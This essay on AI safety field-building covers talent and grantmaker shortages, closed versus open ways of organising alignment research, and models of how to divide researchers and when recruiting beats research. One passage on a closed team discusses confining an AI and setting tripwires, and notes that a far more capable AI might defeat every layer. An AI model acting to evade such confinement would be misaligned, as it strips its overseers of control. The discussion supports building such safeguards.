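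The real shortage is probably less severe. Some graduates return to a doctorate or a company, and others already work well alone. An organisation can also split the supervisor's job. A research manager who is not a brilliant researcher can keep projects on schedule and notice when a junior is stuck, while the senior researcher judges the ideas. The senior researcher might then be able to supervise five juniors instead of four. However, the field-builder who reviewed the hiring literature in April 2026 found that research managers were also especially hard to hire.

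### AI tools and junior researchers

The people MATS Research interviewed mostly expected AI tools to worsen the shortage, not ease it by helping juniors work without a supervisor. Some teams at leading AI companies had begun to use AI agents that could build entire software features. Experienced engineers noticed when the code was badly designed and told the agent how to improve it, but junior engineers often accepted it, and somebody had to rewrite it later. Juniors who produce more code with these tools may also give their supervisors more to check.

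Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work. They wanted people with research taste and strategic judgement who could direct AI systems and deal well with other people. Most of the technical organisations still preferred Iterators, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the experiments. In a later comment, the author said that AI companies were already looking for a mixture of the two types.

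Data from the wider economy show a similar pattern. According to Vivek Haldar's summary of research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 16% relative to the least exposed. The fall was especially steep for junior software engineers, while engineers in mid-career or later saw no comparable fall. Job adverts were more encouraging, but they reflect hiring plans rather than actual hiring. Neither measure covers AI safety separately, and other changes in the technology industry may explain part of the fall.

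If employers stop hiring juniors because AI can do their work, they also stop training the people who would have replaced their senior staff. This matters less if AI systems soon take over most of the research.

### Operations staff and founders

The claim that researchers are easier to find than other staff comes mostly from organisations that train or hire those other staff. In April 2026, the organisers of a new programme for generalists (people who run projects, programmes and organisations) wrote that research posts often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Other posts, they wrote, might attract hundreds of applications but no more than five from people who met the main requirements. By their count, about seven programmes trained some 300 people a year for work other than research, a small fraction of the number in research fellowships. The organisers were advertising their own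 programme, and they did not name the employers, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

Employers can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside AI safety. People disagree about whether they can do the same for programme managers, chiefs of staff and field-builders. One of the organisers thought that a programme manager at a small organisation makes strategic decisions every week and may need months to learn enough about the field. A person with a similar job at a think tank covering dozens of subjects disagreed, and expected a good manager to learn enough in two or three weeks. In an earlier, smaller set of interviews, one AI safety organisation described a senior professional who arrived with no experience of the field, learned enough in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. Another organisation solved its shortage by hiring someone through a personal recommendation.

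These cases suggest that some of the shortage comes from where employers look. Outsiders also struggle to prove themselves. In a comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), Ben West, who wanted to hire generalists, said that applicants should demonstrate success in the work they want to do. He admitted that this is particularly hard for generalists. An operations manager's best work may be preventing a crisis, which is harder to show an employer than a research paper.

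The evidence on founders is thinner. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field drives potential founders away by giving more status to researchers and writers than to people who start organisations. Its author, who had founded an AI safety organisation, admitted the conflict of interest and called the post "a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like". One LessWrong reader agreed that many more people should found organisations but thought the post's arguments were weak. The reader pointed out that the most obvious founders in AI safety had started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, so having more founders is not automatically good for safety.

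The April 2026 reviewer found no solid evidence that too few people wanted to found organisations, and knew of no incubator that had reported a shortage of founders. Some funders have money and a list of projects but can't find anyone to lead them, which is better evidence of a shortage. Coefficient Giving is in this position, as its search for grantmakers shows.

### People who know how governments work

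For policy work, the people MATS Research interviewed wanted candidates who knew policy and had direct experience of government. Many technically strong applicants did not know which agencies existed, how Congress differed from the executive branch or how officials actually made policy. Reading teaches only part of this. A person also has to learn when a proposal has a chance, how to work with political opponents and when to accept a partial success. Some government jobs also require a particular nationality or a security clearance, so employers can't always choose from the whole field.

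But people with this experience have had trouble getting in. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly for federal, state and local government. Several people in AI safety had told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for the field. She replied that public health workers constantly make decisions with too little information and money. This is one person's experience, but it shows how employers could report a shortage while rejecting people who might end it. MATS conducted too few policy interviews to show how common this is.

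### Grantmakers

The strongest evidence of a shortage outside research concerns grantmakers, the people who find, assess and recommend projects for funding. In March 2026, a grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving spent 20 minutes on an estimate and guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work full-time for AI safety. Including managers and advisers would raise the range to between 70 and 90.

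Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute in 2012 and is now a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, he said, that money would usually go unspent for another year. It often hired fewer people than planned, and it had just extended an application deadline because too few people had applied. It had also closed a call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time designing new projects and finding founders for them.

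A recruitment notice is not neutral evidence, but closing a call for proposals is more convincing than an opinion given in an interview, because the funder loses good applications by doing so. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* adds that other large funders also report too little staff time, and that the field will need dozens more grantmakers. The article discloses that its author used to work for Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The forecast depends largely on money that employees of AI companies may give away after their companies go public.

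Muehlhauser expected Coefficient Giving to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI projects in 2026. If each grantmaker handled $30 million to $100 million, this would take 10 to 33 grantmakers. The shortage therefore depends less on distributing this money than on how carefully staff choose grants, how many new projects they try to create and how much more money arrives.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes worked as a grantmaker, doubted that the money had to wait. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, hires people like him for a month or two to distribute millions, and he asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this worked well. Muehlhauser answered that some organisations wanted money from other funders, some had received a grant recently, some could use more only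 on work below Coefficient Giving's standard, and others were waiting for somebody to examine their plans. He thought temporary staff could assess applications, but that finding a founder for a missing project took much more time and knowledge.

Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated from McAleese's headcount and assumed that the field had 1,400 full-time equivalents and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. At roughly ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would cover about three organisations, which did not seem too many to him. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the headcount was too low, and that the people who might join the field if they had funding mattered more than those already in it. Abramovitch was not persuaded, and thought that if money was plentiful and good projects were scarce, some grantmakers should go and run projects themselves.

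Another commenter, Buhl, suggested that funders could investigate each grant less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. The former Coefficient Giving grantmaker behind the estimate of 30 to 60 replied in June 2026 that funders already seemed to be doing so. Less investigation would move money faster but let through more bad projects. How much would be lost depends on whether the extra investigation had been catching them.

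Alexander also complained that funders appeal for applicants and then reject thousands of capable people. Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient Giving had hired several grantmakers straight from university or graduate school who were soon directing large sums. A reader later pointed out that the four he named had all been to Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser added that he could take on only so many beginners before he needed more experienced managers to supervise them.

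## How should alignment researchers be organised?

Once alignment researchers have been found and paid, someone still has to decide where they should work, whom they should tell about their results and which ideas they should try. The Singularity Institute wanted a closed team that would build a safe AI itself, while Karnofsky preferred a field whose members publish their results openly. AI companies have since set up their own safety teams, which made up about a tenth of the field in McAleese's count.

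### A closed team

Yudkowsky's main argument for a dedicated team, made at an October 2013 meeting that Open Philanthropy transcribed, was that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem on its own and that he didn't expect this to change. MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it". A single team can also keep dangerous results to itself.

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), thought such a team would lose the race to AGI. They understood the plan as working out a complete theory of Friendliness, then using it to build a safe AGI before anyone else built an unsafe one. The Institute was ahead on the theory because hardly anybody else was working on it, but they saw no reason to expect it to be ahead on building AGI. AGI projects of the time, such as OpenCog, were big, messy combinations of whatever techniques seemed to work. A team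 that accepted imperfect methods and ignored safety would have fewer constraints and would probably finish first.

People at the Institute had told Fox the opposite. They argued that nobody can add safety to a finished AI, so research on Friendliness has to settle much of the AI's basic design, and a good design would speed up building the AI. Fox and Sotala compared such a design with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that researchers had managed to implement only in toy systems. The Institute's design would need similar compromises, and a proof about the ideal version would not cover them.

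Fox and Sotala wanted some of the effort to go into imperfect safety measures for messy systems. They preferred a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety to a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. Multiplying each chance by the level of safety gives 16% for the first option and 10% for the second, but the figures were only illustrations, and the comparison depends on whether the 40% is realistic.

Yudkowsky had seen many ideas that he believed had no chance of working, though their inventors thought they might have a 40% chance. A self-improving AI might modify itself a billion times. If each change carried an independent risk of even one in a hundred million of corrupting its goals, the chance of its goals surviving would be (1 − 0.00000001)^1,000,000,000, or about 0.00005. A safe design therefore has to remove the independent risk from each change. Yudkowsky thought that people who were satisfied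 with 40% would never look closely enough to notice this.

A defender of the critique replied that the critics had already granted this point for an AI that improves itself explosively soon after it is built, and that the disagreement was over whether that would happen. If progress were slower, the defender argued, some people could use imperfect measures to keep early systems from killing everyone while others finished a better theory. The critics were right at least about the race, since alignment researchers today study language models, which developers built without a theory of Friendliness. That doesn't show that imperfect measures will be enough for much more capable systems.

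Readers also discussed how a team could protect itself if its proof of safety turned out to be wrong. One recommended several layers of protection, such as confining the AI and setting tripwires that reveal dangerous behaviour. If three layers each failed one time in ten, independently, all three would fail together only one time in a thousand. But an AI much more intelligent than its designers might find a single weakness that defeats every layer. Yudkowsky accepted tripwires as a way of discovering that a design had failed and that the team should abandon it, but he expected careless developers to correct the visible problem and carry on.

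Somebody at the Institute then answered Fox's questions and conceded that its AGI design probably would not have a lead over others. They said the Institute would try to build relationships with the leading AGI researchers and share its work on Friendliness with them, except where this seemed dangerous. But a team that depends on outsiders using its results has less reason to be closed.

### Could a team trust its own judgement?

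Wei Dai (2012), in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, feared that investigating whether Yudkowsky's approach was feasible and safe could itself be dangerous. Many people at the Institute apparently thought it was too early to say, and wanted a serious investigation before anyone decided. But the researchers might overestimate their abilities, refuse to write off years of work or become attached to their status as Friendly AI researchers. Even if the team decided to give up, a member who disagreed could leave and use everything the team had learned to start an AGI project.

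One reader thought the Institute should rely more on how the team is organised than on finding unusually rational people. It could ask a separate group to judge feasibility. Members of that group would not go on to build the AI, so they would have less to lose by saying no. But people who understand the subject well enough to judge it are also likely to be attached to it. Another reader mentioned a group that writes software for NASA, whose testers are half-hostile to the programmers and try to catch their mistakes. In public cryptography, dozens of teams submit designs for a new standard and then attack each other's. The person who suggested copying this doubted that a Friendly AI organisation would have enough people or money to do so.

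Two teams could also check the same work separately, as publishers sometimes do with proofreaders. Suppose the first proofreader finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second caught 12 of the first's 20, or 60%. If the second catches 60% of all the errors, there are about 25 in total. Together the proofreaders found 23, so about two remain.

This estimate works only if the teams miss different things. A commenter objected that separate teams' mistakes are not independent, citing Hatton's 1997 paper on software. If both teams had learned the same false idea about human values from Yudkowsky, neither would report it, and the estimate would look reassuring.

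Dai thought these safeguards would at least double the resources a team needed and would slow it down compared with people who didn't care about Friendliness. One commenter imagined that governments could afford an unsafe AGI in 2090 but a safe one only in 2120, and asked whether they would all wait thirty years. Someone answered that nobody would be tempted if the unsafe version were certain to kill them. But a proof that one design is safe would not prove that all others are deadly, and a government might persuade itself that its own design was safe.

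In 2013, someone at MIRI replied that the question was not yet urgent, because MIRI was still years away from recruiting such a team. This person thought there was only a slim chance that a non-profit would build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, but that the research could still be useful, for example by showing how difficult the problem was and which parts MIRI could hand to outsiders. Dai did not think these benefits were worth the risk. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), Dai added that, judging by past attempts at philosophical problems, one team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to as many as a Friendly AI would require.

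Dai's argument seems stronger than the one about speed. A faster team could finish first and still be wrong, and the checks that might reveal its mistake would slow it down.

### An open field

An open field provides some of these checks without a special budget. If a researcher publishes a mistaken argument, others can refute it and may build their reputations by doing so. In 2012, too few people worked on Friendly AI to hold anything like the cryptographers' contests. There are now enough teams, though many are very small, to attack each other's designs. Publishing also reaches people who would never join a safety organisation. Fox and Sotala wanted the Institute to offer its theoretical insights to other AGI developers, who could use them in their own safety measures.

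The objection to publishing is that careless developers can read the same papers. One commenter argued that researchers may have to learn how to make an AI pursue any goal they give it long before they work out which goal to give. If they published the first result, somebody else could build a powerful AI with a bad goal in the meantime. This is a reason to withhold results that make AI more capable. It applies much less to a test that reveals when a system is deceiving its users, since a careless developer gains little from it.

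The Institute decided case by case what to publish. Its representative told Fox that Yudkowsky and a few others would meet the following week to decide whether to publish one result. Low-risk questions could be public, and Yudkowsky was writing a series of posts on open problems in Friendly AI.

Deciding case by case whether to publish is sensible but difficult. Researchers have to guess what a result will lead to, and they can't ask many outsiders without revealing it. This approach also works less well for a whole field than for one organisation. If five groups discover the same thing and four keep it secret, the fifth can still publish it. The four lose the chance to have others check their work, and careless developers get the result anyway. To keep results secret across a field, the groups therefore have to agree on what to withhold, which requires a way to discuss it privately.

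### Safety teams inside AI companies

Fox and Sotala had already suggested that the people building messy AGI systems might be better placed than the Institute to make those systems safe. A company's own researchers can study a system before its release and ask colleagues to change how they train it. Outsiders mostly have to use open models or public interfaces, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellows do.

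A company team can also get its results used more directly. Michael Dickens, who reviewed work on AI risk for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that safety research reduces risk only when AI companies and governments adopt it. An employee has to persuade managers and colleagues, but an outsider usually first has to find somebody at the company who will listen.

However, the managers can say no. OpenAI employed Aaronson but did not use his watermark. Dickens notes that companies which failed to meet a requirement in their own safety policies have edited the policy. The staff may also become less willing to criticise. When Fox asked about persuading AGI developers, the Institute's representative recalled Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make people understand something if their salary depends on not understanding it. The remark could also apply to safety researchers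 employed by a company. Dai's worries about status and wasted effort apply to them at least as much as to a small non-profit, because their employers have far more money and prestige at stake.

The best reply is Fox and Sotala's argument for imperfect measures. If companies are going to build these systems anyway, some protection is better than none, and somebody inside them has to provide it. Accepting this argument doesn't require trusting a company to judge itself. Dickens would like the law to make companies keep the promises in their published safety policies. He expects this to be easy to advocate for, but too weak to prevent extinction on its own.

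Much of the practical work on alignment requires access to the newest AI systems, so it makes sense for many researchers to work at the companies that build them. But a company's employees shouldn't be the only people who decide whether its product is safe, and outside researchers can more easily publish findings that the company would dislike.

### Why everyone shouldn't choose the best approach

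Whoever employs them, researchers may still all work on the same idea. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) shows how this could happen in a community of reasonable scientists. In 1774, almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, but thirty years later the theory had been abandoned. Kitcher imagined that an experiment in 1787 lowered its probability from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist worked on whichever theory was more probable, they would all have switched as soon as they heard the result, leaving nobody to develop a theory that was still almost as likely as its rival.

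Kitcher thought science sometimes benefits from stubborn people. In the 1920s and 1930s, physics seemed to show that continents could not move, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the idea of continental drift. Their persistence was useful, even if most of their colleagues had better reasons at the time.

His clearest example is about methods. Chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and can either use X-rays or build models from guesswork. They all agree that X-rays give each of them a better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only the models would have worked, so a community that had kept a few people building models would have solved the problem.

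Kitcher described the chance that a method succeeds when *n* people work on it as

p(n) = P(1 − e^(−kn))

*P* is the chance of success with unlimited people, and *k* measures how quickly additional people help. The first few researchers make the most difference, and each later one adds less. At some point, the next person can therefore do more good on the less promising method. With *N* people and equal values of *k*, it is best to divide them if

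ln P₁ − ln P₂ < kN

where *P₁* belongs to the better method. Dividing them makes sense if there are many people, if a few people can achieve a lot, or if the methods are similarly promising.

### Ten researchers and two approaches

Imagine that ten alignment researchers can work on approach A or approach B. With *n* people, A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.7^n) and B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.7^n). This is Kitcher's formula with *k* at about 0.36. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that two methods could not both succeed, but here the two are independent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

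1 − (1 − A)(1 − B)

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.583 | 0 | 0.583 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.576 | 0.090 | 0.614 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.565 | 0.153 | 0.632 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.551 | 0.197 | 0.639 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.529 | 0.228 | 0.637 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.499 | 0.250 | 0.624 |

The ten researchers have the best chance of success, 64%, if seven work on approach A and three on approach B. Each of them would correctly say that A is more likely to work, but if all ten therefore choose A, the group's chance falls to 58%. The tenth person on A adds only 0.7 percentage points, while the same person working alone on B would add 3.8, even though B would probably still fail.

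Kitcher suggested that selfish scientists might do better. Suppose each approach has its own prize, and everyone on a successful approach is equally likely to win it. With all ten on A, each has a 5.8% chance of winning. Someone who moves to B has a 9% chance. A second person who follows raises their chance from 6.4% to 7.7%. A third would have a 7.1% chance on A but only 6.6% on B, so they stay on A. The group ends up with eight on A and two on B, which gives it a 63% chance of success even though no one tried to help the group.

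An alignment researcher who chooses an unfashionable approach may be more likely to become known for it, but will find fewer mentors who can supervise the work or write a reference. Since employers rely heavily on references, beginners have a good reason to choose a popular approach. Fellowships that let mentors pick fellows for their own projects also distribute beginners across approaches in roughly the same proportions as the mentors.

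Kitcher considered another case, in which an approach makes little progress until enough people work on it. A person who moves to B alone achieves almost nothing, so nobody moves. He thought laboratory directors could solve this because they can move a whole group at once. In alignment, a funder could do the same by paying for a team of five to work on B instead of funding five separate people who like it.

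The best division also depends on how the approaches are related. If A and B could never both succeed, as in Kitcher's model, it would be best to have six people on A and four on B. If B could work only in circumstances where A also worked, anyone moved to B would be wasted, and moving three people there would lower the chance of success from 0.58 to 0.55. Two alignment methods that both rely on people recognising a bad answer may fail together on questions that people can't judge, so funding both would give less protection than their different names suggest.

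In reality, nobody knows that the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. Kitcher admitted that scientists have only a rough sense of whether too many people are using a method. Michael Weisberg, who has criticised Kitcher's model with Ryan Muldoon, proposes in *Division of Cognitive Labor* to imagine research as a landscape that scientists discover as they explore it. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues that a good division depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on individuals' incentives. Both points apply to alignment. Its researchers disagree so much about what is promising that many will choose B because they think it is better. This spreads them out while the disagreement lasts, but they also read each other's work and may persuade each other too soon.

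### When less communication helps

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used computer simulations to show that scientists sometimes do better as a group when they know less about their colleagues' results. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain his model with a group of doctors. An old drug works in 50% of patients. A new one works in 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. The simulation then repeats these steps:

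1. Each doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug that he or she currently thinks is better.
2. Each doctor sees his or her own results and those of certain colleagues.
3. Each doctor uses Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, to update his or her opinion of the new drug.

Doctors learn about the new drug only from patients who take it, so if a run of bad luck persuades every doctor to give it up, there will be no more results to correct the mistake. In a group where everyone sees all the results, one unlucky batch can quickly lead every doctor to give up the drug. In a ring, where each doctor sees the results of only two neighbours, bad results spread slowly and somebody is more likely to keep testing. Zollman found that the ring took longer to agree but was more often right.

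Research on stomach ulcers is a real case of a group giving up too early. Several doctors had reported bacteria in the stomach, but a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found none, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. The study had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found the bacterium decades later and received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

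Rosenstock and colleagues repeated Zollman's simulations with many other parameter values, running each combination at least 10,000 times. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage shrank to less than 2% when the new drug worked in 51% of patients, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 doctors and a new drug that worked in 50.1% of patients, as in Zollman's simulations, the ring always found the better drug but took an average of 1,977 rounds, while the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time and took 20. Limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and little difference between the options.

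Alignment is often like that, because a particular approach may have only a handful of researchers and few informative experiments. But alignment researchers may disagree about whether an experiment succeeded, while the doctors know whether a patient recovered. Nobody knows which version of the model fits alignment research, or whether any does. The delay also matters more than in the simulation. The field may have only a few years, so a small gain in reliability would not justify taking a hundred times as long.

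Zollman's result doesn't support secretive teams either. In the ring, every doctor shares results with two colleagues, so a good discovery eventually reaches everyone, whereas a closed team may never share what it finds. Rosenstock and colleagues also mention models in which more communication helps, including one by Holman and Bruner where some participants are only trying to push their own view. That model is a reason to want plenty of outside contact when companies have a commercial interest in the answer.

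To avoid a premature decision, they also recommend that some researchers keep testing an approach that currently looks worse, and that the field demand more data before it accepts or rejects an idea. Everybody can still see all the results. In simulations by Jingyi Wu of the London School of Economics, groups sometimes did better if their members copied any solution that was better than their own instead of always copying the best. This also kept different solutions in use for longer. For alignment, the lesson is to keep paying a few capable people who work on unpopular ideas, and to let them read everything.

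### Calls, problem lists and forums

A large funder comes closest to what Kitcher called a philosopher-monarch, somebody who can decide how many scientists work on each idea. Funders do this partly through calls for proposals, which offer money for work on chosen topics. Dickens lists recent calls for technical research from the UK AI Security Institute, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. He decided to look for opportunities elsewhere because so many grantmakers were already looking for neglected technical ideas.

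A call can make it reasonable for somebody to work on B when all their colleagues prefer A. Judging by Myers's study of research grants, though, a call will probably do more to keep people who already like B working on it than to convert people who don't. That may be enough, since the example needs only three people.

Several independent funders are also safer than one. If the staff of Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, judged every proposal separately and always chose the likelier approach, they could again put all ten researchers on A. To avoid this, they would have to compare whole sets of grants, which takes time, and grantmakers are already scarce.

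A published list of problems costs much less than a call and lets newcomers begin without waiting for a grant. But it directs people towards problems that somebody can state clearly. Yudkowsky promoted the Löbian obstacle because it could be stated clearly, although it may not have been central. If the most important problems are still vague, a list will send too many people to the clear ones. Whoever compiles the list could reduce this risk by marking which problems they consider central and which are mainly useful as practice.

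Forums are useful for finding out what other groups intend to do. Fox had gathered from conversations that the Institute considered it useless to promote safety to other AGI projects. When he wrote this on LessWrong, the Institute's representative replied that outreach could work, but would probably be more effective once the Institute had clearer arguments and better results. The exchange took little effort and cleared up his misunderstanding of a central part of the Institute's strategy.

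A forum also brings the field closer to Zollman's fully connected group, because everyone reads the same popular posts. A shared office does the same for the people who have lunch there. Results spread faster this way, but so does a respected researcher's dismissal of an idea. A funder can limit the damage by asking the people who still believe in the idea what evidence would change their minds, and paying them to look for it.

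These tools mostly divide people between research topics. How people are divided between doing research and putting it into practice may matter more. Dickens estimated that work on getting governments and companies to adopt safety measures receives less than 10% as much money as research. He also cited Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three AI governance researchers for every advocate. Dickens had only three months for his review and had not seriously tried to measure the funding, so his figure may be far off. If it is roughly right, Kitcher's argument suggests that the next person could achieve more by helping to get existing research adopted than by adding to it. This assumes that there is already something worth adopting. Dickens thinks there is for AI regulation, but he also thinks that researchers are nowhere close to solving alignment.

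## When does recruiting others beat doing the research?

A person who could do alignment research can instead recruit others to do it. The usual argument for this is that a successful recruiter adds the work of everyone who joins because of her, rather than just her own. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, includes outreach, community building and training programmes such as MATS among his eleven priorities because they "can be a multiplier on everything listed above". He counts thousands of people working full-time on such priorities, compared with more than 100,000 working to speed AI up. Todd is not a neutral source, since he co-founded 80,000 Hours, which he recommends alongside MATS.

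Time spent recruiting can produce less alignment research than the same time spent doing the research. Recruits need training, some would have joined the field anyway, and others may be ready only when there is little time left to use their work.

### The arithmetic of one year's recruiting

Suppose alignment research can still affect the outcome for Y more years, and a researcher spends the first of them recruiting. She gains k additional researchers. Each does q times as much research a year as she would, but only after d years of training. She does research herself for the remaining Y − 1 years, so the total, measured in years of her own work, is

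(Y − 1) + kq(Y − 1 − d)

If she had done research throughout, the total would have been Y. Recruiting wins if the recruits more than make up for the year she lost, which means

kq > 1/(Y − 1 − d)

Only people who would not otherwise have entered the field count towards k. A one-in-ten chance of bringing in one such person counts as 0.1. If each extra fellowship place adds 0.2 of a researcher, she has to fill five to reach k = 1.

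With two years of training and ten years left, kq has to exceed 1/7. She could meet this by recruiting one person slightly more than a seventh as productive as herself. With four years left, the threshold is 1, so she has to add more than one researcher as good as she is. With three years left, her recruits finish training just as time runs out, and recruiting cannot win. The length of training matters nearly as much as the time left:

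| Years left | Half a year of training | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | cannot win | cannot win |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | cannot win |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.33 | cannot win |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

A recruiter who expects advanced AI in twenty years can recruit almost anyone with promise, but one who expects it in six should look for experienced engineers who need only a few months of training, and leave first-year doctoral students to others.

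The researcher can repeat the calculation every year. If kq is 0.5 and training takes two years, recruiting is worthwhile as long as more than five years remain. If she starts with ten years left, she should recruit for five years and then do research for five. Her recruits contribute 12.5 years of work and she contributes 5, for a total of 17.5, compared with 10 if she had never recruited. This assumes recruiting stays equally easy, although the most interested people usually come first.

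The formula leaves out the time spent supervising recruits. Suppose a researcher recruits two people half as productive as herself, with six years left. They will do the equivalent of three years of her research. If each takes up a fifth of a supervisor's time during two years of training, the supervisor loses 0.8 of a year. Recruiting them is still worthwhile if the supervisor is about as productive as the researcher. If the supervisor is three times as productive, the loss is equivalent to 2.4 years of the researcher's work, the net gain is only 0.6, and she should have stayed in research. The formula also treats every recruit as a gain, though some may go on to make AI more powerful.

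It also assumes that ten people can do in one year what one person does in ten, but some research has to happen in sequence. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) compared such research to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish each storey before starting the next. If a theory needs five steps of two years each, it takes ten years however many people join, so someone who could begin the first step should probably do so.

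### Early work and late work

Ord, writing about existential risks in general, thought the value of an hour's work depended heavily on when somebody did it. His main reason for delaying research was what he called nearsightedness. A person might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that the danger lay elsewhere, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work, or that regulation mattered more. Someone who waits can see the problem better. Money, influence and willing people lose less value this way, because they can move to whatever turns out to matter.

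Ord thought three kinds of work gain from an early start. The first is checking whether the movement is heading in the wrong direction. The second is education, which is useful for longer if it comes first. The third is recruitment, because recruits can recruit others, and their number may grow exponentially until most of the people who are easy to reach have joined. Ord guessed, without giving data, that one early hour of movement-building could produce a hundred hours of later work. He also thought it quite plausible, again without data, that specific research done at once had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

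His conclusion depended on having plenty of time. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. For the subgroup of leading researchers, the date was 2050. With 26 years left and two years of training, and without allowing for research becoming more valuable later, the formula's threshold is 1/23, which almost any competent recruiter would meet.

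The same reasoning gives a different answer now. Ord recommended more meta-work "over the next decade", and that decade ended in 2024. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* reports that when MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was nine years until AGI. About six of those years remain, which puts the threshold at 1/3. The estimate comes from one small group whose members disagreed widely (one expected AGI in 52 years), but a recruiter who accepts it needs to be roughly eight times as effective as one in 2014.

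Nearsightedness has probably become less of a problem as well. In 2014 nobody knew what sort of machine to study, but researchers can now measure deception in systems that millions of people use. MIRI would disagree, because it thinks most alignment research is beside the point or assumes away the central difficulties. If it is right, people are still working on the wrong things even though they now have the systems to study.

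The threshold depends heavily on whether research gains or loses value with time. Modellers working for the Center for AI Safety assumed that it loses 20% with each year of delay. With ten years left, the seven years a recruit could work would then be worth only about two years of research today, and the threshold would rise from 1/7 to about 1/2. Even with unlimited time, it would never fall below 0.39. Ord's assumption has the opposite effect. Neither assumption has much evidence behind it, and the choice between them can matter more than a person's skill at recruiting.

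Ord later added a reason for early research that Owen Cotton-Barratt had pointed out to him. If the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it, so each year of work will matter more. For example, a recruiter with kq = 0.5 might think it equally likely that three or eleven years remain. If training takes two years, a year of recruiting yields nothing in the short case and four years of work in the long one, for an average of two. A year of research yields one year of work in both cases, so recruiting seems better. But if a year of research is worth five times as much in the short case, research averages three and recruiting still averages two. People who are unsure how much time is left therefore can't just put their average guess into the formula.

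### Reasons to stay in research

Muehlhauser warned in *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* that people who did only meta-work for a while often never did anything else. In the ten-year example, a researcher who recruits for all ten years instead of stopping after five reduces the total from 17.5 to 14, which is still more than if she had done only research. The loss is much greater if her recruits imitate her, because people who spend their whole careers recruiting other recruiters do no research, and each can believe that the next person will. Muehlhauser recommended small donations as a remedy, but a firmer one would be for a recruiter to decide in advance to stop once a set number of years remain.

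MIRI did switch from community-building to research in 2013. In 2017 it began a new programme with much more engineering, but by December 2020 Nate Soares, then its leader, considered that programme to have "largely failed". So leaving meta-work on time doesn't ensure that the direct work succeeds. MIRI's experience may even support Ord's point about nearsightedness, since its researchers committed several years to an approach before they could tell whether it would work.

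Another objection is that people who don't do the research can't know what it needs. At the 2013 meeting that Open Philanthropy transcribed, Muehlhauser described a strategic question he did not expect to answer "from a philosopher's chair". A team that narrowly fails to build a Friendly AI might produce an AI that kills everyone in pursuit of something pointless, such as making paperclips, or one that keeps people alive in terrible conditions. He wanted to know how many of the near misses were of the second, worse kind, and how much extra work it would take to get past them. The answer would help decide whether a team should try at all, but he expected to learn it only by trying to build such systems.

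A reader of his 2012 article had already pointed out that mathematics done for one design shows what is dangerous about that design, but that many other routes to AGI exist. The reader was right, as companies went on to build language models, which MIRI's mathematics did little to explain. Still, a recruiter who has never tried the work will find it hard to tell newcomers what is worth doing, or to notice that a course teaches outdated problems. A commenter on *AI Risk and Opportunity* connected with the Future of Humanity Institute, Ord's institute at Oxford, was asked about the value of strategy compared with work on the problem itself. The commenter sensibly replied that both were needed and that people should be able to move easily between them.

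Good research may also recruit people without a recruiter. Ord accepted that early research could give a subject the academic credibility it needs to attract mainstream researchers, and Aaronson mentioned early technical work among the things that changed his mind about alignment. If a year of research itself draws in j people of the same quality, the condition becomes

(k − j)q > 1/(Y − 1 − d)

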